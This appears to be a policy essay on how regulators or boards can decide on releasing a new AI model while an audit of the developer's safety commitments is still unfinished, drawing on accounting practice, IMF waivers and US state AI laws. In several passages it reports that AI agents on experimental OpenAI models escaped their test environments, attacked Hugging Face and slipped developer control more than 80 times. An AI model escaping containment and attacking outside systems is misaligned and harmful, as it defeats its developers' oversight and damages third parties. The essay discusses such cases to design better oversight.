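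A harder problem is that a company can keep working on models it never releases. A hold on public releases alone would not have covered Anthropic's internal Model 2. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises a related plan, under which a company must persuade outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. If it fails, it must halt development until it addresses their concerns. Westover warns that this would discourage companies from releasing models or running them on revealing tests, so the public would know less about what AI can do.

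A release hold also comes too late to protect a model's weights, because a thief can copy them as soon as they exist. If the developer's servers are badly guarded in October, withholding Model B from customers does not make the servers safer. Westover makes a similar point about research secrets, which a thief could take even if the company never deployed a dangerous model. A reviewer worried about security should therefore demand the evidence before training starts. Anthropic's six-week delay comes at the right stage for this, whatever its effect on the pace of AI progress.

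Westover's most serious objection is that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under pressure to approve, and their approval could become a formality. This is much less of a problem for an audit of commitments, because an assessor doesn't need a mature science of AI risk to check whether a model was tested on 3 May, before staff started using it on 5 May. But the assessor would learn little from this about how dangerous the model is.

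Developers could also escape such a hold by promising less. If only precise promises can delay a release, a company's lawyers will prefer a promise to "consider" something. Stelling and colleagues found that much of the wording is already like this. A hold would work better if the law set minimum commitments, which a company could not weaken before an audit.

### When the assessor is slow

A hold gives the assessor power over the release date as well as over the findings. An assessor can be slow without meaning any harm, because it has too few staff or has unexpected questions after reading the first set of logs. It also has an incentive to take longer, since clearing a company that later turns out to have lied would damage the assessor's reputation, while the company bears most of the burden of another month of checking. If the assessor charges by the day, it also earns more from the extra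 month. Westover also fears that auditors could treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety, and under a hold they could do so just by taking longer to check some of them.

One remedy is to let the developer release Model B unless the assessor reports a breach within a fixed period, such as 60 days from the start of fieldwork on 12 August. This would prevent the assessor from blocking the release by doing nothing, but it would also let the developer secure the release by stalling. In the example, the assessor would still be waiting for answers when the deadline passed on 11 October.

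The deadline should therefore be extended by one day for every day the assessor spends waiting for the company. If the company took 15 days to answer the follow-up questions and 18 to correct the draft, the deadline would move to 13 November. The assessor could give the board its corrected findings on 1 November, 12 days early. The two sides might still disagree about whether an answer was complete, so a third party would have to settle such disputes quickly.

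Even if the deadline is fair, it is odd to treat missing it as approval, because an unfinished check has not shown that the company kept its promises. It would be better to require the assessor to submit its findings so far at the deadline, with a list of what remains unchecked. The reviewer would then have to decide and give reasons. The assessor could not stop the release by being late, and nobody could present an unfinished check as a pass.

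### Holding Model B

Under the strict rule, the company holds Model B from 1 October until the report arrives on 15 November, or until 1 November if its board is the reviewer. Even then, the report won't cover the months when staff may have started using Model B.

A hold limited to commitments that bear on the new model would be shorter and, for the testing promise, more informative. The reviewer could ask the assessor to compare the date staff first used Model B with the dates of its test results. If the records are in order, this might take a day. If staff used the model before it was tested, the developer has broken its promise on the model under review, and the reviewer has good reason to keep the hold.

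The promise to report incidents within 15 days also matters for Model B, because its release will reach many more people and the developer will often be the first to learn of any problems. The assessor finished its fieldwork on 22 September, so it may need only a few more answers about incidents, but it can check only the incidents that the developer noticed. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that OpenAI took days to discover that hundreds of its agents had escaped their test environments in July. The assessor should therefore also examine how the developer detects incidents.

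The security promise also matters for Model B if the developer stores both models' weights on the same systems. Delaying the release won't protect Model B's weights. The reviewer could instead require the developer to immediately reduce the number of people who can copy the weights, and to delay training the next model until the security finding is ready. A board could order both measures. A regulator could do so only if its statute gives it authority over what the company does internally before a release.

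If the checks on testing and incidents took until 15 October, Model B would come out 14 days late instead of 45. The security finding would come a month after the release. Once Model B was out, the reviewer could no longer press for the finding by holding back the model, but could still delay the training of its successor.

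## The case for provisional approval on interim statements

A reviewer who releases Model B on 15 October, a month before the security finding is due, is already approving it on incomplete evidence. The reviewer could do so openly, and two weeks earlier, by granting provisional approval on 1 October. The company and the assessor would sign statements about what they know so far, and the approval would expire on a fixed date unless the finished audit supported it.

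By then the assessor has spent six weeks reading logs and interviewing staff. Under a strict hold, a company whose records have looked clean for those six weeks still waits as long as one that nobody has visited.

Provisional approval can also keep pressure on a company to finish the audit. Under a hold, a company that delays the audit loses future sales. If a provisional approval ends on 30 November, a company that delays the audit past that date has to withdraw Model B from paying customers, which is probably worse for the company.

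An executive who must sign a statement also has a reason to look at the records first. If Anthropic's executives had needed to sign one before each release, they would probably have admitted their late round of evaluations at the next release, without waiting for a new policy.

The case for provisional approval assumes that the reviewer can withdraw it. That works for a model that runs on the company's own computers. If the company publishes the weights, anyone who has downloaded them can keep them after the approval is withdrawn, so a reviewer shouldn't give provisional approval to such a release.

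### What the signatory has to write

An executive's statement that the company remains fully committed to safety is no use to a reviewer, because no later finding could prove it false. A better model is the letter that managers sign when outside accountants review a listed company's quarterly accounts. The specimen letter in the PCAOB's *Auditing Standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, the rulebook for auditors of US public companies, has signature lines for the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the chief accounting officer. They confirm that they have handed over all financial records and the minutes of board meetings, and that they know of no allegations of fraud from employees, former employees, regulators or others. If they do know of one, they list it in the letter as an exception and say where they disclosed it.

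An interim attestation about AI safety should treat each commitment separately and use the wording that was in force at the time. Policies change so often that saying the company "complied with its policy" could mean several things. The attestation should also state the period it covers, and the company can include July, August and September, which the audit leaves out.

For each commitment, the signatory should describe the evidence in enough detail for an assessor to confirm or refute it later. "We reviewed our security" is too vague, but an assessor could check the claim that "the head of security compared all 212 copies of the weights with the list of approved staff." The signatory should also list exceptions, such as a missed deadline, and open items, such as logs that nobody has read yet. A reviewer should be suspicious of a long attestation that lists no exceptions.

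The people who sign an interim statement should be the ones who would know whether it is true. A chief executive who has never asked about the security of a server room can still truthfully write "to the best of my knowledge" about it, so the head of security should also sign the security part, and both should say whom they asked.

A false statement needs a penalty, and the options depend on the reviewer's powers. A board can withhold an executive's bonus or dismiss them. A regulator can fine the company if its statute allows. A government tester working under a voluntary agreement can do little more than stop relying on the company's statements and explain publicly why. The penalty should be much heavier for a lie than for an honest mistake, but the company should still lose its approval if that approval depended on a mistaken statement.

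Finally, the attestation needs an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to state their assumptions and lapse automatically if a key assumption no longer holds. An attestation should do the same, expiring early if, for instance, the company moves the weights to new servers or rewrites the policy.

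### The company's word and the assessor's

The company can account for every day up to the one on which it signs the statement, and its staff know where the records are. But it has a stake in what the statement says, and Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust companies that assess themselves, given how self-assessment has gone in other industries. Even an honest company can get its facts wrong, as Anthropic did when it miscounted the worrying answers in its staff survey.

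An assessor that gives negative assurance is more independent but has seen less. By 1 October it has examined a sample of records from January to June, and its statement is only as reliable as that search. If the company kept no logs of who copied the weights, the assessor would find no sign of copying even if someone had copied them. Under the PCAOB standard on quarterly reviews, AS 4105, serious weaknesses in a company's controls can make an effective review impracticable. An AI assessor should likewise refuse to give negative assurance when the records are too poor to reveal a breach.

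Some invented numbers show how much each statement might help. Suppose the reviewer starts with a 20% estimate that the company has seriously broken a commitment. Let *m* be the chance that such a breach would go unmentioned in a statement. After a clean statement, the chance of a breach is:

0.2*m* ÷ (0.2*m* + 0.8)

This assumes that a company that kept its promises always gets a clean statement.

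| Who has given a clean statement | *m* | Remaining chance of a serious breach |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 20% |
| Company, with a weak penalty for falsehood | 80% | 17% |
| Company, with a strong penalty | 40% | 9% |
| Assessor, after fieldwork | 30% | 7% |
| Assessor and company, with a weak penalty | 24% | 6% |
| Assessor and company, with a strong penalty | 12% | 3% |

On these figures, the company's statement is nearly worthless unless the company would lose something by lying. The last two rows are too optimistic because they are calculated as if the two statements were independent, when a company that has hidden a theft from its assessor will also sign a false attestation.

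The reviewer still has to decide whether 3% is low enough. It probably is if the breach would be a string of late incident reports, but it may not be if the breach would mean a thief has the weights of a model that can help build a biological weapon.

### Bridge letters and quarterly reviews

Companies that buy cloud software often ask the seller for a SOC 2 report, which is an independent accountant's report on the seller's security controls. The more thorough kind covers a past period, often six months or a year. If that period ended some time ago, the seller can write a *bridge letter* stating whether its controls have changed significantly since then and whether it knows of any problems. The letter customarily covers at most about three months. Only the seller signs it, because the accountant has not examined those months.

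The developer could write a similar letter on 1 October covering July to September. But a bridge letter extends a finished report, and the developer doesn't yet have a finished report for January to June.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires an independent accountant to review a company's quarterly accounts before the company files its quarterly report. Under PCAOB rules, the accountant compares the figures with earlier periods, reads minutes and questions managers, but ordinarily doesn't have to seek other evidence for their answers. The accountant also doesn't test the company's controls. If nothing seems wrong, the accountant would state in a written review report that they are "not aware of any material modifications" that the accounts need, and that a review is substantially narrower than an audit. The company should mark every page of the figures as unaudited.

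Accountants may review a company's quarterly figures only if its latest annual accounts have been audited or are being audited. They use what they learned from the audit to decide what to ask in the quicker review. AI assessors mostly lack this background, so the first interim statements about AI commitments will deserve less trust than quarterly reviews do, even if the wording is identical.

The rules also require a company to include the accountant's report if it says in a filing that an accountant has reviewed its figures. A developer that announces that an outside assessor has found no problems should likewise have to publish the assessor's statement, including the list of what remains unchecked.

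Accountants can also give a firmer answer to a narrower question. A company that has reported a serious weakness in its financial controls can ask its auditor whether the weakness still exists. According to *PCAOB's AS No. 4* (2005), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog, the auditor can give an opinion partway through the year and tests only the controls that management has identified as addressing the weakness. Under the PCAOB standard, the auditor seeks reasonable assurance, a high level of confidence well beyond negative assurance. An AI assessor could do the same for a single commitment. If an earlier audit had found that too many people could copy the weights, the assessor could check only whether the company had fixed that problem.

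### The 135-day limit

When a company sells new shares or bonds, the bank handling the sale usually asks the company's accountants for a *comfort letter* to find out whether anything has gone wrong since the last accounts. According to Mondaq (2020), the sale typically can't close without one, and the letter helps the bank show later that it investigated the company properly. The bank therefore has legal reasons to care what the letter contains, whereas a reviewer who faces no consequences for a bad approval may accept a vaguer statement.

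Under the PCAOB standard AS 6101, accountants writing a comfort letter can give negative assurance about changes since the last period they audited or reviewed, but only up to a date less than 135 days after that period ended. If they audited the period to 31 December, the last such date is 14 May. For later dates, they may only list the procedures they performed and what they found.

The invented audit would fail this test. The report arrives on 15 November, 138 days after the audited period ends, so an accountant could no longer give negative assurance up to that day. The assessor is in an even weaker position on 1 October because it has not finished any audit or review from which to count the days. If it followed the accountants' rule strictly, it could report only the procedures it performed and what it found. For example, it might report that it compared the test dates of 12 versions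 of Model A with the dates staff first used them, and that the test came first in 11 cases. This would be more useful to the reviewer than a general statement that nothing seems wrong.

A 135-day limit would be too long for a company that releases a model every 80 days. The limit for AI should be shorter, and the period should end early when a new model or a major security change makes the old findings out of date. Quarterly reviews would help because each completed review would restart the period.

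Assessors could adopt the accountants' rules on wording as they stand. The PCAOB's *AS 6101 ARM Amendment* tells accountants not to use words such as "check" or "test" unless they explain what they did. They may not state that nothing else of interest has come to their attention, since they can't know what would interest the bank. They are also not supposed to comment on "adverse changes", because the phrase has no clearly understood meaning. Nor are they supposed to confirm a number just because they can count. An AI assessor who writes that security "appears robust" would break the spirit of all these rules.

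### How the IMF lends before the figures arrive

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) faces a similar gap when it lends to governments. It pays out a loan in instalments, and its board normally reviews the borrower's progress every six months. Some conditions, called *performance criteria*, are important enough for the IMF to stop paying if the country misses them. For example, a government might have to keep its unpaid bills below a set amount on 30 June, but the board might meet before the June figures are ready.

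The board can then grant a *waiver of applicability*, which lets the country draw the money although nobody knows whether it met the condition. To grant it under the IMF's *Guidelines on Conditionality*, the board must be satisfied that the programme will succeed and that there is no clear evidence that the country will miss the condition. When the country is known to have missed the condition, the board can excuse the miss only if the programme will still succeed, either because the miss was minor or temporary or because the government has taken corrective action.

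An AI reviewer should also distinguish unverified commitments from known breaches. Provisional approval is for a commitment whose status is unknown. If the assessor has already found that staff used Model B before testing it, the reviewer needs to judge that breach, even if the approval would have an expiry date.

Under the IMF's *Establishment of General Policy to Condition Waiver Decisions* (2000), a waiver of applicability is valid only if the country truthfully said the figures were unavailable. Its figures on the same condition for the previous period must also have been accurate, if the condition applied then. The AI developer would fail the first requirement if it claimed that evidence about Model B's testing was unavailable, because an assessor could compare the dates in a day. Provisional approval should therefore cover the security commitment, which takes months to check, but not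 the testing commitment for Model B.

The IMF can also act when the information turns out to be wrong. *Misreporting and Noncomplying Purchases in the General Resources Account* covers money a country drew because incorrect information made it appear to meet the conditions. The board can look back four years from the day the IMF's head notifies the country, and normally expects repayment within 30 days. If the country doesn't repay, the IMF suspends further instalments. The board can instead excuse the breach if it was minor or temporary, or if the country has since adopted suitable new policies. A country may have to repay even if it made an honest mistake.

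This remedy works better for loans than for AI models, because a country can return the money but a developer can't undo what people have done with a model. The AI equivalent of repayment would have to include a fine or the loss of the next release.

The IMF also expects members to report data on performance criteria within two months, and its staff must explain any longer delay, according to its *Operational Guidance Note on Program Design and Conditionality* (2024). The invented audit takes 138 days, more than twice the IMF's two months.

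### Conditions to attach

Without conditions, a provisional approval differs from an ordinary one only in the warning attached to it. The reviewer can first limit who may use the model, for example to 5,000 business customers whose identities the company has confirmed. If the company skipped a safety test, fewer people could then exploit any flaw the test would have found, though the limit would not stop someone who stole the model's weights from using it.

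The reviewer can then widen access in stages. The company will probably want each stage to start on a fixed date, but tying the stages to progress in the audit gives it a reason to cooperate. For example, the reviewer might let the company serve the next group of customers on the day it answers the assessor's last follow-up question.

Before the release, the company should show that it can withdraw Model B. It could move a sample of customers from Model B back to Model A and record how long this takes and what breaks. It would also have to keep Model A running. Without such a test, a reviewer may discover in November that a hospital's software no longer works with the old model.

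The approval should lapse automatically, so that Model B stays available only if the reviewer decides to keep it available. The IMF uses this method with some loan programmes for poorer countries. It can extend a programme that has gone off track if an agreement to rescue it seems imminent, but the programme expires at the end of the extension unless the board has completed a review. The IMF also applies it to the Policy Coordination Instrument, a programme without loans. If a six-monthly review is three months late, IMF staff have to update the board, and the programme ends after about 15 months without a completed review.

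The last condition is that a company can't receive a second provisional approval while the first is still open. Otherwise it could release Model C based on Model B's unfinished audit, and provisional approvals would accumulate. This restricts a company less than it might seem. Suppose every half-year audit takes 138 days, a model needs provisional approval only when the last completed half-year is still unverified, and the company has a new model ready every 80 days after Model B.

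| Model ready | Latest half-year verified? | Wait under a strict hold | Wait with provisional approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October (Model B) | No, due 15 November | 45 days | None |
| 20 December | Yes | None | None |
| 10 March | No, due 18 May | 69 days | None |
| 29 May | Yes | None | None |
| 17 August | No, due 15 November | 90 days | None |
| 5 November | No, due 15 November | 10 days | 10 days |

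Only the November model is delayed, because the August model's approval is still open. The rule would constrain a company more if it released models in quick succession, as OpenAI did in late 2025.

### When signing becomes a habit

People who sign or receive the same form every few months stop reading it. IMF waivers are common. Egypt requested waivers of applicability in a review that the IMF published on 13 August 2026, and the catalogues IDEAS and EconPapers list similar requests from Mauritania in 2026 and Sri Lanka in 2025. An IMF assessment from 2005 found that waiver rates for conditions on structural reform had not fallen and had even risen in some programmes. Those waivers were for conditions that countries had missed, so the finding is more worrying for AI, because forgiveness remained common even when the failure was known.

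Sri Lanka also shows how an error can survive repeated reviews. Daily FT's *IMF backs Sri Lanka with waiver on data reporting breach* reports that the government understated its overdue bills in three consecutive programme reviews, although a programme condition allowed no overdue bills. IMF staff noticed the error during a routine budget check. The IMF's mission chief called the underreporting inadvertent, and the country received a waiver after taking corrective action. Reviews are normally six months apart, so the wrong figures probably stood for a year or more.

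A reviewer can't prevent signing from becoming routine, but can make a careless signature easier to catch. The final audit report should compare each sentence of the attestation with what the assessor found and list the errors. The assessor could also pick one item at random and check it before the reviewer decides. If the company claims that it reviewed all 212 copies of the weights, the assessor can ask that afternoon for the records of ten copies. These measures work only if the attestations are specific. If companies are allowed to sign general ones, the objection is correct and the reviewer would do better to ignore the attestations.

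The other danger is that the temporary approval never ends. By 30 November, customers may have built products on Model B, and the company will warn that withdrawing it would harm them. Drug regulators face the same problem when they approve a medicine before the confirming trials are finished, as they sometimes do. The board of an AI company has another reason to give in, because the company earns money every week the approval is extended.

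Limiting the number of customers makes it easier for the reviewer to let the approval expire, since this would disappoint 5,000 businesses rather than a hundred million people. Customers should also know the expiry date when they sign up. The reviewer should allow at most one short extension, and only if the assessor caused the delay. If the company caused it, customers should go back to Model A on the published date.

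These measures still rely on a reviewer willing to use them. A government tester that can't block a release can't make an approval expire either, so the company could keep Model B on sale. Such a tester would only be giving advice, and calling it "provisional approval" would be misleading.

### A draft for Model B

Before making the 1 October decision, the reviewer asks the assessor to compare the dates of Model B's safety tests with the date staff first used it. The assessor finds that the tests ended on 8 August and staff began using the model on 11 August. That commitment is now verified for Model B and needs no provisional treatment.

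On 30 September the chief executive and the heads of security and testing sign an attestation covering 1 January to 29 September. The assessor signs its own statement, which covers only January to June. With invented details, the two might look like this in outline:

| Commitment | Company's statement | Assessor's procedures and findings | Exceptions and open items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the model weights | 212 copies, all by approved staff, and no known theft | Compared 40 copies made from January to June with the approved list; all matched | Copying logs missing for 9–11 March; nobody outside the company has examined July to September |
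| Test before staff use | Tested every version of both models in time | Compared dates for 12 versions of Model A; 11 were in order | The record for one version of Model A has no date |
| Report incidents within 15 days | Four incidents, all reported in time | Matched three incidents from January to June to dated reports | The fourth happened in July; the assessor is still asking how the company detects incidents |

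The company agrees in the attestation to correct any error within three days of discovering it. The attestation expires on 30 November, or earlier if the company changes where it stores the weights. An executive who knowingly signed a false statement loses the year's bonus and faces dismissal. The reviewer then sets these conditions:

1. From 1 October, the company may offer Model B to 5,000 confirmed business customers. Its weights stay private.
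2. The company may offer Model B to all its business customers once it has answered every follow-up question. The general public has to wait for the audit report.
3. The company must already have shown that it can return customers to Model A within 24 hours, and it keeps Model A running until the end of the year.
4. The approval ends on 30 November unless the reviewer has read the report and renewed it. If the assessor is late through its own fault, the reviewer may extend the approval once, by 14 days.
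5. The company can't receive provisional approval for Model C while this one is open.
6. If a statement that the reviewer relied on proves false, the approval ends immediately.

The three days of logs missing from March are the hardest item. They aren't clear evidence of a breach, so a reviewer using the IMF's test could still approve Model B. But three days is long enough to copy the weights, and sending customers back to Model A in November would not undo that. The reviewer should ask the assessor to investigate those three days first, and should not let the company start training Model C until the assessor has an answer.

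## The case for judging the new model alone and penalising broken commitments later

A reviewer could also leave the missing March logs to an investigator or a court. On 1 October, the reviewer would then only have to decide whether Model B is safe to release, and testers can answer that by testing Model B. If the audit later shows that the developer broke a promise in March, a regulator can fine the company.

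### Why old promises might not matter on release day

Tests give the most direct evidence of danger. Gomez and colleagues want audits to cover much more than models, but they accept that examining a model gives the strongest signal about its dangerous capabilities. Many developers already have outsiders test models before release, so a reviewer who relies on tests needs few new arrangements. In September a tester can find out whether Model B could help someone build a biological weapon, while the audit report in November will describe what staff did with Model A.

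Some promises also go out of date before anyone checks whether they were kept. For example, holding back a model because Anthropic had missed a testing deadline would have meant enforcing a rule the company had just dropped, perhaps for good reason.

As a penalty, a hold is also poorly matched to the seriousness of the breach. Suppose a company has annual revenue of $500 million and expects a new model to increase sales by a fifth. A 45-day hold costs it about $12 million in sales, whether the assessor eventually finds stolen weights, one late incident report or nothing at all. Its customers, who broke no promise, also have to wait. A fine is set after the finding, so it can be proportionate to the breach. An investigator who isn't holding up a launch also has time to demand records and hear the company's explanation.

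Governments mostly seem to favour this approach. Gomez and colleagues cite evidence that the United States and China both expect to manage AI risks as they arise rather than restrict development in advance. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. His office praised the law's "commonsense guardrails" for building public trust while "continuing to spur innovation" (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). According to the law's preamble, targeted interventions "should balance the technology’s benefits and the potential for material risks". A California State Assembly analysis called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

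Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, thinks the law requires very little. He told Fortune (2026) that companies must "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of their choice and be honest about following it. OpenAI also wanted more regulation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

### What three state laws require, and when

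California's law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, served as a model for the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Most of the duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

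| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 for safety frameworks and audits |
| Publish a report on a new model | By the day of release | By the day of release | By the day of release |
| Publish and justify a major change to the safety framework | Within 30 days | Within 30 days | Within 30 days |
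| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Independent audit of compliance | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Does an unfinished audit delay a release? | No | No | No |

The release-day report must summarise the company's assessment of catastrophic risks from the model, the results, and how far outsiders took part. It must also describe the steps the company took to follow its own framework for that model. The laws therefore already require something like an interim attestation, but only about the new model. The developer would have to describe how it tested Model B but could leave out whether it had secured Model A's weights in March. A materially false statement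 can bring a fine, unless the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

New York and Illinois require a large developer to file one document before it may operate, a disclosure statement that lists its names, addresses, main owners and contact people but contains nothing about safety. If the developer fails to file, the state can fine it $1,000 a day, about what a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in every minute.

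Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act required audits, but the final law doesn't, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law does create an office with power to write rules, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The office may consider extra reporting requirements, so it could perhaps demand a signed statement on every open commitment before a release. It probably couldn't block the release if the statement was worrying.

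Under all three laws, stolen model weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. A developer that discovered the theft of 2 January would not have to report it under this heading before it caused such harm, so the legal deadline alone would not bring the theft to light until then. The invented developer's own promise to report safety incidents may be broader, and a company that breaks its own framework can face a fine.

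Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of leading AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A company that never has the audit done can be fined, but the law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

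That could mean a long wait. Suppose the first audit covers the whole of 2028 and takes 138 days after the year ends, as in the invented example. The company receives the report on 18 May 2029 and publishes it on 17 June. If a breach occurred on 2 January 2028, the public would learn of it 532 days later. By then, a company releasing a model every 80 days would have released six or seven more.

Other states are developing rules for AI auditors. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two new California laws, one to develop standards for AI auditors and one to bar anyone not on a state register from offering AI audits. Virginia is studying a licensing scheme. These measures may eventually make audits quicker, but neither California law requires developers to be audited.

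### What the EU asks for before a release

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires a fuller account. Signatories agree to give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models by the time they place it on the market. The report explains why the company considers the model's large-scale risks acceptable, and describes the tests and safeguards behind that judgement. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it first sends an interim version.

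The AI Office therefore sees much more than American companies must publish in their summaries. But it doesn't have to approve the report before the release, and the report is mainly about the new model. The Code also calls for companies to have someone assess whether their risk management is adequate and to report the results to the board. Gomez and colleagues point out that each company can choose who does this. The Code doesn't require companies to wait for the results before releasing a model.

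### How large a late fine has to be

If nobody blocks the release, the threat of a later penalty has to persuade the company to keep its promises. Suppose a company gains *g* by breaking a commitment. An investigator finds the breach with probability *q*, and the company pays a fine *F* after a delay of *L* years. The company discounts future costs at a yearly rate *d*, meaning that it cares less about a payment the later it falls due. If it cares only about money, the fine deters the breach only if:

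*g* < *qFe*^(−*dL*)

A company just above New York's threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day. Even if the state found every breach immediately, the maximum fine for a first violation would be less than 18 hours of the company's revenue.

Suppose the company skips ten days of safety tests to release a model early, and the model adds a fifth to its sales. The company gains about $2.7 million, ignoring running costs. The table assumes the state has an even chance of finding the breach, the fine comes a year later, and the company discounts at 10% a year. Each row uses the maximum fine.

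| Maximum fine | What the threat is worth | Does it deter a $2.7 million breach? |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, first violation: $1 million | $0.45 million | No |
| RAISE Act, later violation: $3 million | $1.4 million | No |
| RAISE Act before its amendment, first violation: $10 million | $4.5 million | Yes |
| EU AI Act, for a company this size: €15 million | €6.8 million | Yes |

The fine would have to be about $6.1 million to deter this breach. New York's original maximum was high enough, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that lawmakers cut it by nine-tenths, to $1 million. Unlike New York's maximum, the EU's rises with the size of the company, because it is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover. A company with a hundred times this one's revenue would take in $1 million in under 11 minutes.

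The laws don't specify whether each untested version of a model is a separate violation. If a court counted them separately, a developer that skipped the tests on all 12 versions of Model A could owe fines of up to $34 million in New York and $12 million in California.

Delay matters less in this formula than the chance of getting caught. At a 10% discount rate, waiting 138 days for an audit reduces a penalty's deterrent effect by less than 4%, while halving the chance of discovery reduces it by 50%. This favours penalising breaches later, because a slow audit deters almost as well as a quick one. Later penalties work less well on a company that expects the next year to decide which AI developers survive. At a 100% annual discount rate, a fine imposed a year late loses 63% of its deterrent effect.

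Some broken promises are much easier to discover than others. Anyone can see whether a company has published a report on release day. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's law in February 2026, which OpenAI disputed, and made a second accusation in September. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control. If OpenAI had let too many people copy its weights, no outside watchdog could have noticed. Without an audit, the state would have to rely on a whistleblower, a victim or luck to find out. Penalising breaches later therefore still depends on somebody finishing the audit, even though the release doesn't wait for it.

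Publicity may deter a company more than the fine does. If news of the skipped tests cost the company 1% of a year's revenue, or $5 million, its expected loss from the fine and the publicity together would be about $2.7 million, almost what it gained by skipping them. Publishing audit reports, as Illinois requires, could therefore matter more than the size of the fine. The White House accord is voluntary, so it relies on publicity alone.

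Financial liability stops working as a deterrent when the harm is large enough. All three laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A company with $500 million in revenue might go bankrupt before paying for that much damage, so it has little financial reason to care whether the total is $1 billion or $10 billion.

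### California's case against OpenAI

California is now trying to penalise OpenAI after the fact. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. California opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued on 16 November, 118 days after the announcement.

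That is 20 days less than the invented audit takes, but filing a lawsuit only starts the process of establishing what happened. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about how safely it tested models. It also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, even an investigator with legal powers can struggle to get records that, under a hold, a company would have to show an assessor before a release.

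OpenAI disputes the state's account of its conduct. Its spokesperson told Boone (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026) that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The first page of the complaint cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. These older laws may give the state more to work with, since it wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices it calls risky. Taking the profit as well as a fine changes the condition for deterrence to:

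*g* < *q*(*g* + *F*)*e*^(−*dL*)

Under the same assumptions, adding a $1 million fine means the threat can deter breaches worth up to about $830,000 to the company, up from about $450,000. That is still well below $2.7 million, because the company keeps the whole gain whenever nobody finds the breach.

### Who tests the new model

Judging Model B by its tests assumes that the tests are sound. If the developer runs them, the reviewer is relying on the same staff and procedures that the unfinished audit is examining. An assessor might discover in November that staff regularly left out the hardest tests, and the reviewer would then have approved Model B on results that meant little. Anthropic reviewed itself in 2024 and found gaps of this kind in some of its evaluations.

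Testing can itself also be dangerous. California alleges that OpenAI tested "models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed and exploitable testing environment". It says that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. In an August letter on behalf of several states, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) complained that OpenAI had not confirmed that its isolated environment was really isolated. A company's record of keeping its promises about testing is therefore relevant to its next model even before release.

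Supporters of this approach can reply that outsiders should run their own tests. Several already do. Gomez and colleagues mention Apollo Research, which looks for scheming and deception, and Irregular, which measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The EU's Code also expects independent testing of the most advanced models, except in some cases, such as when a company can't find a qualified tester.

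This reply seems good when tested with some invented numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Model B is dangerous, and a harmless model always passes. A sound testing process misses 10% of dangerous models, and a faulty one misses 60%. The reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that the developer's process is faulty, so on average it misses 20% of dangerous models, the same share as an outside tester.

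| What the reviewer knows | Chance that Model B is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| It passed the developer's tests | 2.2% |
| It passed, and an audit found the testing process sound | 1.1% |
| It passed, and an audit found the testing process faulty | 6.3% |
| It passed the developer's tests and an outsider's | 0.4% |

On these figures, a second test by an outsider reassures the reviewer more than a clean audit would, and it can be ready by 1 October. But the figure in the last row holds only if the two testers make mistakes independently. If the developer gives the outsider an older version of Model B, or too little time with it, both can miss the same danger. The reviewer should at least have someone confirm that the outsider tested the version going on sale.

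Outside tests also come late for a model that staff already use. Gomez and colleagues warn that such tests may not be feasible for internal models that change quickly. If staff started using Model B on 11 August, an outsider who tested the release version in September could not show that the August version had been safe to use.

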